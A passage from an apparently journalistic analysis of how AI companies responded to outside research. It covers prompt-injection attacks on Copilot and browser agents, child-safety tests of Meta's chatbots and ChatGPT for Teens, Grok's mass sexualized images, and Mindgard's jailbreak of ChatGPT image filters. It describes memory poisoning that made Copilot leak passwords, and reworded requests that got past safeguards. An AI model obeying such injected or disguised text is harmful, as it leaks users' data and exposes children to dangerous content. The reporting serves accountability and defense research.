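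The clearest change is in what companies let agents do. Besides the limits on web addresses, OpenAI gave its Atlas browser, released in October 2025, a mode that keeps the agent out of the user's accounts. On sensitive sites, the user has to keep the page open and watch. OpenAI's agents also ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases. Willison had complained that the launch announcement said too little about injection, and within days OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described these protections in a long post. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, said it gave the most detail he had seen. OpenAI must have built the protections before he complained, so his criticism can at most have prompted the explanation.

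Developers have also begun to publish test results. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, broke down the success rates of injection attacks by product type, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. VentureBeat wrote that nobody had previously put numbers on the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on prompt injection. These figures let customers compare products, although the companies choose most of the tests.

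Some bug bounty programs now pay for injection flaws, as Microsoft's payment to Rehberger shows. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the policies that addressed it, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. Companies still make exceptions. Willison (2025) noted that in November 2025 Google listed data theft and code execution through injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its programming tool. The listing made them ineligible for rewards while Google worked on a fix. Google also marked one of De Ceukelaire's reports, about a leak through Chrome's AI assistant, as "Won't Fix".

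Firms that merely add a chatbot to their website may be less prepared. When the security company Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar, it got no answer and tried again through LinkedIn. Pen Test Partners then had to defend itself against a suggestion of blackmail. Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email and said it had addressed some of the problems, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was unclear exactly what the train operator had fixed.

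The outside reports clearly caused the Copilot repairs, because each time Microsoft received a private report and then blocked the attack it described. Their influence on the wider changes is harder to separate from commercial pressure. Gruss said in 2025 that every Fortune 500 company he knew was terrified of putting agents into everyday use. He sells protection against these attacks, so he had a reason to stress the fear. Still, a developer that wants to sell agents to such companies has a good reason to publish test results even if no researcher embarrasses it.

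### How well products resist injection in late 2026

The best models now resist most individual attempts. OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026, that in its tests GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which come from material the model reads through a tool (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks matter more for an agent that handles email.

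If the tests are comparable, the remaining 2.87% is an improvement on the 3.77% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but it is still high for a security control. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 1,000 people whose assistants read the message would succeed about 29 times. Real attacks may do better or worse, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the August percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

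Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, with extended reasoning turned on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in more than 99% of cases within 25 attempts. Some of the tested situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which a single average does not show.

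Newer models have improved on such tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. But outsiders were still finding new attacks. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Their targets included Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and one attack poisoned an agent's memory.

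Developers do not claim to have fully solved prompt injection. In his post about Atlas, Stuckey called it an unsolved security problem. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security nonprofit OWASP, described it as an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Whether companies treated the cause

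Companies first addressed reported attack routes one at a time, and some now restrict whole groups of routes. They have also trained models to disobey injected text more often. This training comes closest to addressing the cause, but its success depends on how well it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, and more examples do not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

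Gruss thinks a lasting fix will require either models that separate instructions from data more clearly or mandatory controls in the software around them. He compared the situation to the design flaws that caused decades of trouble in ordinary software. Microsoft eventually dealt with many of those by changing how it wrote programs, but it had known methods for preventing flaws such as buffer overruns. There is no equivalent method yet for making a language model ignore every instruction in an email, so it would be unfair to blame Microsoft for not using one.

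It is fairer to criticize Microsoft for the parts of Copilot that do not depend on solving prompt injection. While investigating the font leak, Rehberger planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, so that Copilot kept leaking passwords in later conversations. Microsoft fixed that attack in December 2025. But the memory feature was on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, the audit logs did not record changes to Copilot's memory. A company investigating a planted memory therefore could not use the logs to find out when it had appeared.

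## Chatbots and children: journalists, test accounts and repeated failures

Companies have much more control over what they permit a chatbot to say to a child than over prompt injection, which has no complete fix. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Over the next year Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, all restricted what teenagers could do. Researchers then registered ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and found that several of OpenAI's new protections worked only sometimes.

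### What Meta's rules allowed

The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which guided the people who built and trained Meta's chatbots. They permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Salon (2025) quoted one example, in which a chatbot could tell an eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". Other passages let chatbots give false medical information or help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the Reuters story carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

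Reuters did not say who had shown it the document, but Meta confirmed it was authentic. Three departments had approved the document, so Meta could hardly dismiss it as one employee's draft and instead called the passage about children an error. The document was still weak evidence of what children had seen. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* pointed out that an answer could be acceptable under the rules without being one Meta preferred.

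Horwitz, then at The Wall Street Journal, had reported in April 2025 on a test in which Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the test contrived, but it stopped its main assistant from doing this on minors' accounts. The passage permitting romantic conversations with children stayed in Meta's rules for another four months. Only the rules document showed that Meta's lawyers had approved something close to the behavior the company had blocked.

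Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play from its rulebook in early August, within days of receiving questions from Reuters and before the story appeared. Meta confirmed this order of events, which makes it unusually good evidence that the questions prompted the deletion. But deleting the passages did not retrain the chatbot, and the larger changes came after politicians had become involved.

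Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after publication. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta, urging it for at least the second time to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. On August 25, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. It also temporarily limited teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters.

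In October Meta announced parental controls for its characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but still let them use its main assistant. By then, Meta was about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, so Reuters' influence on the suspension is hard to estimate. Reuters deserves nearly all the credit for the deletion and some for the August retraining.

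### The families' lawsuits

The most damaging evidence against Character.AI and OpenAI came from bereaved parents. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into what she called an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, CBS News reported. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents found his long conversations with ChatGPT and alleged in their suit that it had helped him plan his death.

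Two nonprofits had been testing chatbots over the same period. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology and entertainment for parents, rated companion chatbots an unacceptable risk for minors in *AI Companions Decoded*. For *Fake friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as three 13-year-olds with different problems and entered 20 prepared prompts from each account. They also ran the prompts repeatedly through the interface that OpenAI sells to developers, and judged 638 of 1,200 answers, or 53%, to be harmful.

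| Date | Pressure on the company | What the company did at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Announces suicide-prevention messages and new limits for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Announces a separate model for teenagers the same week |
| August 6, 2025 | The center publishes its test of ChatGPT | OpenAI replies that its work is ongoing |
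| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Promises parental controls the same day and launches them on September 29 |
| September 11, 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children | Both Character.AI and OpenAI receive the order |
| October 28, 2025 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces the next day that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
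| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' suits | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages |
| August 18, 2026 | Families' suits against OpenAI continue | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens |

The lawsuits explain the timing far better than the tests do. When the center published its findings, OpenAI acknowledged that conversations could move into sensitive territory but did not say how soon it would fix the problems, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Three weeks later, it responded to the Raine family's suit by promising specific controls, which it delivered in about five weeks. A company can't design such controls from scratch that quickly, so the suit probably sped up existing work. On August 4, before either the center's report or the suit, OpenAI had also announced reminders to take breaks.

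Individual complaints seem to have achieved even less. In a separate exercise, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and got one response (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

Character.AI made the most drastic change. It first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed the feature for them by November 25, 2025. The company attributed this to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, though it had been in court for a year by then and a federal judge had let most of Garcia's case go ahead in May. As a defendant, it had good reason not to say that a lawsuit had forced the change. The change also put less of its business at risk than it might seem, since Character.AI said that fewer than 10% of its users gave an age under 18.

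Lawsuits had advantages over tests. OpenAI or Character.AI could object that a researcher's account belonged to a fictional child who asked leading questions, but they could not say that about a real boy's messages. A suit can also force the company to pay damages and hand over internal documents, and it continues after press coverage fades.

Even so, the tests were of some use. When Common Sense Media (2025) assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that November with a Stanford laboratory, it found that leading chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, though they still missed other mental health conditions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was not a defendant in the suits described here, so fear of losing them cannot explain all of the improvement. Prosecutors and regulators also use outside research. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly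 endangering children and misleading parents, and the center says its 2025 study is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The center has an interest in saying so, but such transcripts would plainly help a state that has to prove what ChatGPT told children.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or looks for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company also blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt.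 The families' suits and the loss of its teenage users presumably hurt the company, but it would be wrong to count the bankruptcy as a victory for the people who exposed the app, because an AI company with large costs and modest income could have failed anyway.

The sale has created another risk for the same children. Disney offered $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property. A second bidder offered $10 million for the app, its accounts and users' chats, on condition that the court allows the chats to be transferred without asking users again. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa found a test conversation quoted in a public bankruptcy filing, in which a character who said he was 21 assured a tester posing as a 12-year-old that nobody could see them.

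### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

OpenAI's controls of September 2025 required a parent to open a ChatGPT account and link it to the teenager's, as Consumer Reports explained. The parent would then receive an alert if the teenager showed signs of self-harm. Common Sense Media tested the alerts soon after launch and found that they often arrived more than 24 hours late. OpenAI (2025) also described a planned system for predicting whether a user was under 18, so that children who had not given their age would get the protected version automatically. It introduced the system in January 2026.

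That August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company promised alerts about eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm, a tutoring mode that parents could schedule, and a chatbot that would not imply it had feelings. OpenAI also had stricter written standards for how its models should treat minors.

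Common Sense Media's testing arm had run a full set of tests in July and early August, so it could repeat them after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17 and some registered to 19-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on October 7, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

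Before the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent those prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What ChatGPT's answers to the 201 prompts included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
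| Any resource: a hotline, a professional or general medical help | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

News stories repeated the finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. That finding comes from the third row, where the figure fell by three percentage points, or about six prompts. The share of answers with a hotline fell more, but the change varied widely by topic. It fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Before the launch, nearly every answer to these prompts contained a question, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards.

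The new teen mode may not have caused these changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledged that OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, and the testers did not measure how often two of them would give the same answer the same score. The institute's clinical reviewers also judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT refused to help one supposed 13-year-old restrict her calories and repeatedly told her to see a doctor. OpenAI could even have chosen to emphasize parents over hotlines, though that would be a poor choice for a child in danger from a parent, as in one of the test stories.

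Both before and after the launch, ChatGPT refused every explicit request for the kind of romantic or sexual role-play that had embarrassed Meta. Its filter was weaker when testers approached the subject indirectly. When one asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered in the role of a partner. It also still told teenagers that it had a favorite color and enjoyed their chats, although OpenAI had promised it would not imply it had feelings.

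### The dispute over alerts and ages

To find out what would trigger an alert, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and wrote as one of four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. In the much longer mental health tests, four alerts arrived over several weeks. The two sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two sent afterwards came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on weeks of history, so they might not help a teenager who disclosed a crisis for the first time.

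*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours and that much of this testing had happened too early. After reading a draft of the assessment, OpenAI told the institute that the wait was about three hours and added this to its help page. The institute rechecked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and kept its conclusion. It did not say how many were in each group, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI's objection matters. The change to the help page is small, but the test clearly led to it. Until then, a parent who linked an account could reasonably have assumed that alerts were already on.

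OpenAI and the institute also disagreed about children who register as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately combines several signals and may take up to two weeks to decide, with some extra protections in the meantime. The test therefore ended too soon to show that age prediction fails. But by OpenAI's account, a 13-year-old who has stated her age can spend two weeks with weaker protections than the company advertises for users her age.

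The testers counted it as a failure that a teenager could leave the tutoring mode a parent had scheduled by deleting one word from the message box, but OpenAI confirmed that it had intended this flexibility. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 test runs, often after suggesting that the mode be turned on, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted. The institute says funders have no control over its findings, and its call to keep teenagers off OpenAI's main product does not seem to favor the company.

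### The same questions in four countries

A week after that assessment appeared, the center that had tested ChatGPT in 2025, since renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, ran another study. It published the results as *Safety Not Found* on November 23, 2026. Researchers registered one free ChatGPT account for a 13-year-old in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, and linked each account to a parent's at least a day before testing. From October 13 to 16, they asked the same 30 questions from each account, 10 each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs, starting a new conversation for every question.

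The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. An answer counted as harmful if it contained information or encouragement that could enable the behavior, or made the behavior seem normal or attractive. Harmful answers often included warnings and crisis resources, but these did not change the score, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). In the other 71 tests, the researchers kept trying for up to 20 minutes each, often by presenting the request as homework or fiction. One such request produced a farewell note to the supposed child's parents in 57 seconds. By the end, 98 of the 120 tests (82%) had produced a harmful answer.

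The 82% figure combines the 49 immediate failures with another 49 that the researchers obtained through persistence, so disguised requests worked in 49 of 71 attempts, or 69%. The 82% is also a rate per test, and each test could include many messages, so it does not mean that 82% of ChatGPT's answers to disguised questions were harmful. Every account received the same 30 questions, so the 120 tests cover far fewer than 120 situations. However, OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the researchers counted its unfinished tests as safe, which makes the result slightly more favorable to the company.

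The alerts differed by country.

| Parent account | Alerts received | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2 | Suicide and self-harm |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Suicide and self-harm |
| United States | 0 | None |
| Canada | 0 | None |

According to Brinsa, the British and Irish parents received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, while researchers checked the American and Canadian accounts for at least five days after testing and found none. The center said that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is fair if each dangerous conversation counts as a case, but half of the parents did learn that something was wrong. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, although half of the first answers on that subject were harmful.

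All four accounts were new, so an alert did not require weeks of sensitive conversations, at least in October. That weakens the institute's explanation in the earlier dispute and makes OpenAI's point about linking more plausible. But the American and Canadian accounts had also been linked for a day or more, and the same questions triggered no alerts. OpenAI has a small team of trained reviewers who decide whether to contact a parent, and outsiders can't see whether the software failed to flag these conversations or the reviewers decided against an alert. The alerts that do arrive come much faster than in 2025, when many took longer than a day.

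### What fictional teenagers can show

OpenAI said it was reviewing the center's findings and complained that the researchers' method is not applied consistently across AI products. OpenAI is right that a test of ChatGPT alone can't show whether a rival would do better. But parents who rely on OpenAI's alerts need to know whether those alerts work, which a comparison with other companies would not show.

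A more serious limit is that the researchers chose the prompts because they were dangerous. The 41% rate of harmful answers therefore does not measure how often an ordinary teenager sees one, which is probably very rarely. The fall from 53% in the center's 2025 study also does not show that ChatGPT has become safer, because the researchers used the developer interface in 2025 but teen accounts and different questions in 2026.

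Tests with fictional users can also make a product look safer than it is. The center began a new conversation for each question, but some of the most troubling real cases involved months-long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A teenager in distress may also give hints that adult testers, who know what they are trying to provoke, would not think of.

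OpenAI could resolve much of this, because it can see what real teenagers ask and what ChatGPT tells them. It told Fried that, in its own larger data, ChatGPT had shown crisis hotlines to under-18s more often during the months the Youth AI Safety Institute studied. That could be true without contradicting the institute's tests, which found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that did not call for any. The total number of referrals could therefore rise while depressed teenagers got fewer. OpenAI has not published the feature-by-feature safety figures that would let parents or researchers check.

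## Sexualized images: how X and OpenAI responded to outside findings

In January 2026, people were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women, and some children, in photographs. Grok posts its answers publicly from an account on the social network X, so researchers could count the results. By contrast, researchers who test ChatGPT with invented teenagers cannot see what it tells real ones. X, which xAI owned, restricted the Grok feature within about two weeks. That June, after a security firm got ChatGPT to produce sexualized and violent images, OpenAI added safeguards, but the firm soon got around them.

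### Counting the images

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website. On X, users increasingly tagged Grok under other people's photographs and asked it to show the women in bikinis. In late December X let users edit any posted image with one click, and on December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their *New York Times* article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

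Their estimate of how many were sexualized came out on January 22, the same day as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*. Two smaller counts had appeared earlier. Bouchaud (2026) published the first in *Grok Unleashed* on January 5 for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes.

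| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000, collected without filtering for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or nudifying |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
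| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | 65% were sexualized images of people, or about 3 million |

The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. The newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious figure. The center included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Six of the eight days Bouchaud covered came before Musk's December 31 post. But even Oh's rate, which works out to about 160,000 images a day, was some 85 times the combined rate of the other leading sites for such images, based on TechSpot's comparison.

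Random sampling adds an error of only about 30,000 images either way to the center's total. Sorting errors matter more, because an AI tool did most of the sorting. The tool's F1 score, which falls when it flags innocent images or misses sexualized ones, was 95%. Bouchaud also used an AI model and checked 100 images by hand.

The figure for children is less certain because it is based on few cases. The center found 101 sexualized images in its sample that appeared to show children, reviewed them by hand, and extrapolated to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of those were not sexualized. He checked them and identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

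Some of these numbers changed meaning as people repeated them. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) described "minimal attire" as clothes "digitally removed", although a person in a bikini may have been wearing one in the original image. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) referred to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a narrower legal category that the center had not tried to measure.

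Nobody knows how many of the images were made without consent. The center did not collect the original photographs or the users' requests. Bouchaud did read requests, and found that Grok had complied when strangers asked it to sexualize pictures that teenagers had posted of themselves. His examples show that the abuse happened and took no special skill, but not how common it was.

### Two weeks in January

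Musk at first laughed at the altered images and defended users' freedom to make what they liked within the law. Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2 | French authorities open an investigation after two lawmakers complain |
| January 3 | Musk says that people who use Grok to make illegal content will be treated as if they had uploaded it |
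| January 5 | AI Forensics publishes its count. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives X until January 9 to explain itself |
| January 7 | *WIRED* and AI Forensics report that Grok's own website produces far more explicit images than its account on X |
| January 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026. X limits image generation to paying users and answers Ofcom |
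| January 11–12 | Malaysia and Indonesia block access. Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14–15 | California opens an investigation. X says it will no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" |
| January 22–23 | The two largest estimates appear, and 35 state attorneys general write to xAI |

The best-known numbers, from the *Times* and the center, cannot have caused the restrictions, because X had already announced both restrictions when they were published. The two earlier counts could have contributed, but France had begun investigating before either appeared. Social Media Today attributes the restrictions to the threat of regional bans, which fits the dates well. Victims could see the images under their own posts, so the public hardly needed researchers to discover the failure. The researchers showed its scale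 and provided evidence about the parts of Grok that were harder to see.

The first restriction mostly changed who could use the feature. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. By January 13–14, the share of images with people in minimal attire had also fallen from about half to below 10%, so X had probably started blocking requests shortly before announcing it.

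The restrictions left large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that neither restriction covered Grok's app or website. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still online, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

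### What later tests found

Journalists kept testing Grok and for months found ways around its safeguards. In early February Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualized images of people, even when the user said the subjects had not consented. Around the same time Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) described the new safeguards as flimsy. Reporters who asked X for comment got an automatic reply that read "legacy media lies".

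In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* counted dozens of sexualized AI images of real women posted to X over the previous month. In June, *WIRED* found dozens more images and videos, some of celebrities and one of a member of Congress. Users were getting around the limits with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some of the material disappeared after *WIRED* asked about it, but this addressed only reported examples.

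These reporters found dozens of images in a month, far fewer than the January estimates of millions in nine days. The figures are not directly comparable, because the reporters were searching for examples rather than sampling, but output on the earlier scale would have been obvious. By September, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, X was controlling Grok more tightly, but abuse material that users themselves posted remained a problem. The restrictions on Grok's public account therefore seem to have lasted, though they were never complete.

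Regulators have moved more slowly than X did. In February and March, Ofcom tested X and Grok using its own accounts, much as outside researchers do. It had already determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had made no finding on illegal content by October 14, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography after Ofcom raised it, but Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

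The European Commission had not decided its own case by December 3 either. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, had assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had enforced the Digital Services Act. In Canada, the privacy commissioner's preliminary view was that xAI may have broken federal law by failing to build in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new safeguards worked.

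xAI has meanwhile put the blame on users. In July it sued one, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then owned xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. X replied that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. That may be true of some people who used Grok's separate image generator, the subject of X's statement. It is a poor description of what happened on X in January, when AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough.

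### X's lawsuit against the center

X had already sued the center over earlier reports that X was failing to act on complaints about hate speech. In the suit, filed on July 31, 2023, X blamed the center for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising, according to YubaNet. X alleged breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and objected in particular to the center's scraping of posts.

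Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on March 25, 2024. He wrote that it was "about punishing" the center for its speech, according to Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group*, and that harm from the scraping was not the reason for any money X may have spent in response. X's appeal was still pending in January 2026, when the center published its estimate for Grok.

The suit did not silence the center, but the nonprofit spent eight months in litigation before the first ruling. Smaller groups may have read about the suit and chosen another subject, though there is no way to count them. Gurakar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the ruling a win for researchers' right to criticize platforms without fear of retaliatory suits. However, it is one trial court's decision, and X has not accepted it.

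Besides suing researchers, a platform can obstruct their work by withholding data. In June 2025 the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help it detect accounts that advertise nudification apps, as the Digital Services Act allows. Marsh recalls in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused, using wording it had sent to many other applicants, and never answered the complaint that followed. The same project got app store data from Apple and Google fairly easily. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data. AlgorithmWatch was studying other companies' apps, so its project might not have caught the problem with Grok in time, but X's refusal meant that fewer people were looking for this kind of abuse on the platform.

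### Mindgard and ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British startup, sells red-teaming, which means attacking AI systems to find weaknesses so developers can fix them. A finding that embarrasses OpenAI is good advertising for that service. But the BBC reviewed examples of the images itself, so the main claim does not depend on Mindgard's word.

The firm had reported a related problem before. On January 28, 2026, it told OpenAI that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail to stop sexualized images of real and fictitious people, and it published the finding on February 19, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). In May it reported a different method, in which its researchers slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing as a joke. The altered prompt asked for nothing sexual or violent, but ChatGPT responded with graphic images of both kinds.

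OpenAI had apparently not responded to this report by June 22, according to Malwarebytes, but it had responded to the BBC. The BBC's June 18 story, carried by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, quoted the company as saying it had acted to stop such responses. Graphic Online's version of the story, under the same title, included a redacted image that Mindgard had made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt. Small changes to the wording were enough to get around the fix, the researchers said in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

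In July Mindgard found that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, as Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported. Publicity about OpenAI's flaw had not led its competitor to fix the same flaw within a month.

### Speed, cause and durability

X imposed its first limit six days after France opened its investigation. OpenAI took at least two and a half weeks to make a public statement after Mindgard's private report. This comparison makes X look better than it should, because Grok was posting thousands of sexualized images an hour before X acted, most of them publicly. Nobody had shown that many people were exploiting the failure Mindgard found in ChatGPT's filters.

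X acted when countries threatened to block it, and OpenAI made its statement after questions from the BBC, which has a worldwide audience. Neither company seems to have acted because a researcher asked. The evidence for this is stronger for OpenAI, because it had received Mindgard's report weeks earlier and the BBC's inquiry was the obvious change. With X, so many governments, victims and reporters were complaining at once that their effects can't be separated.

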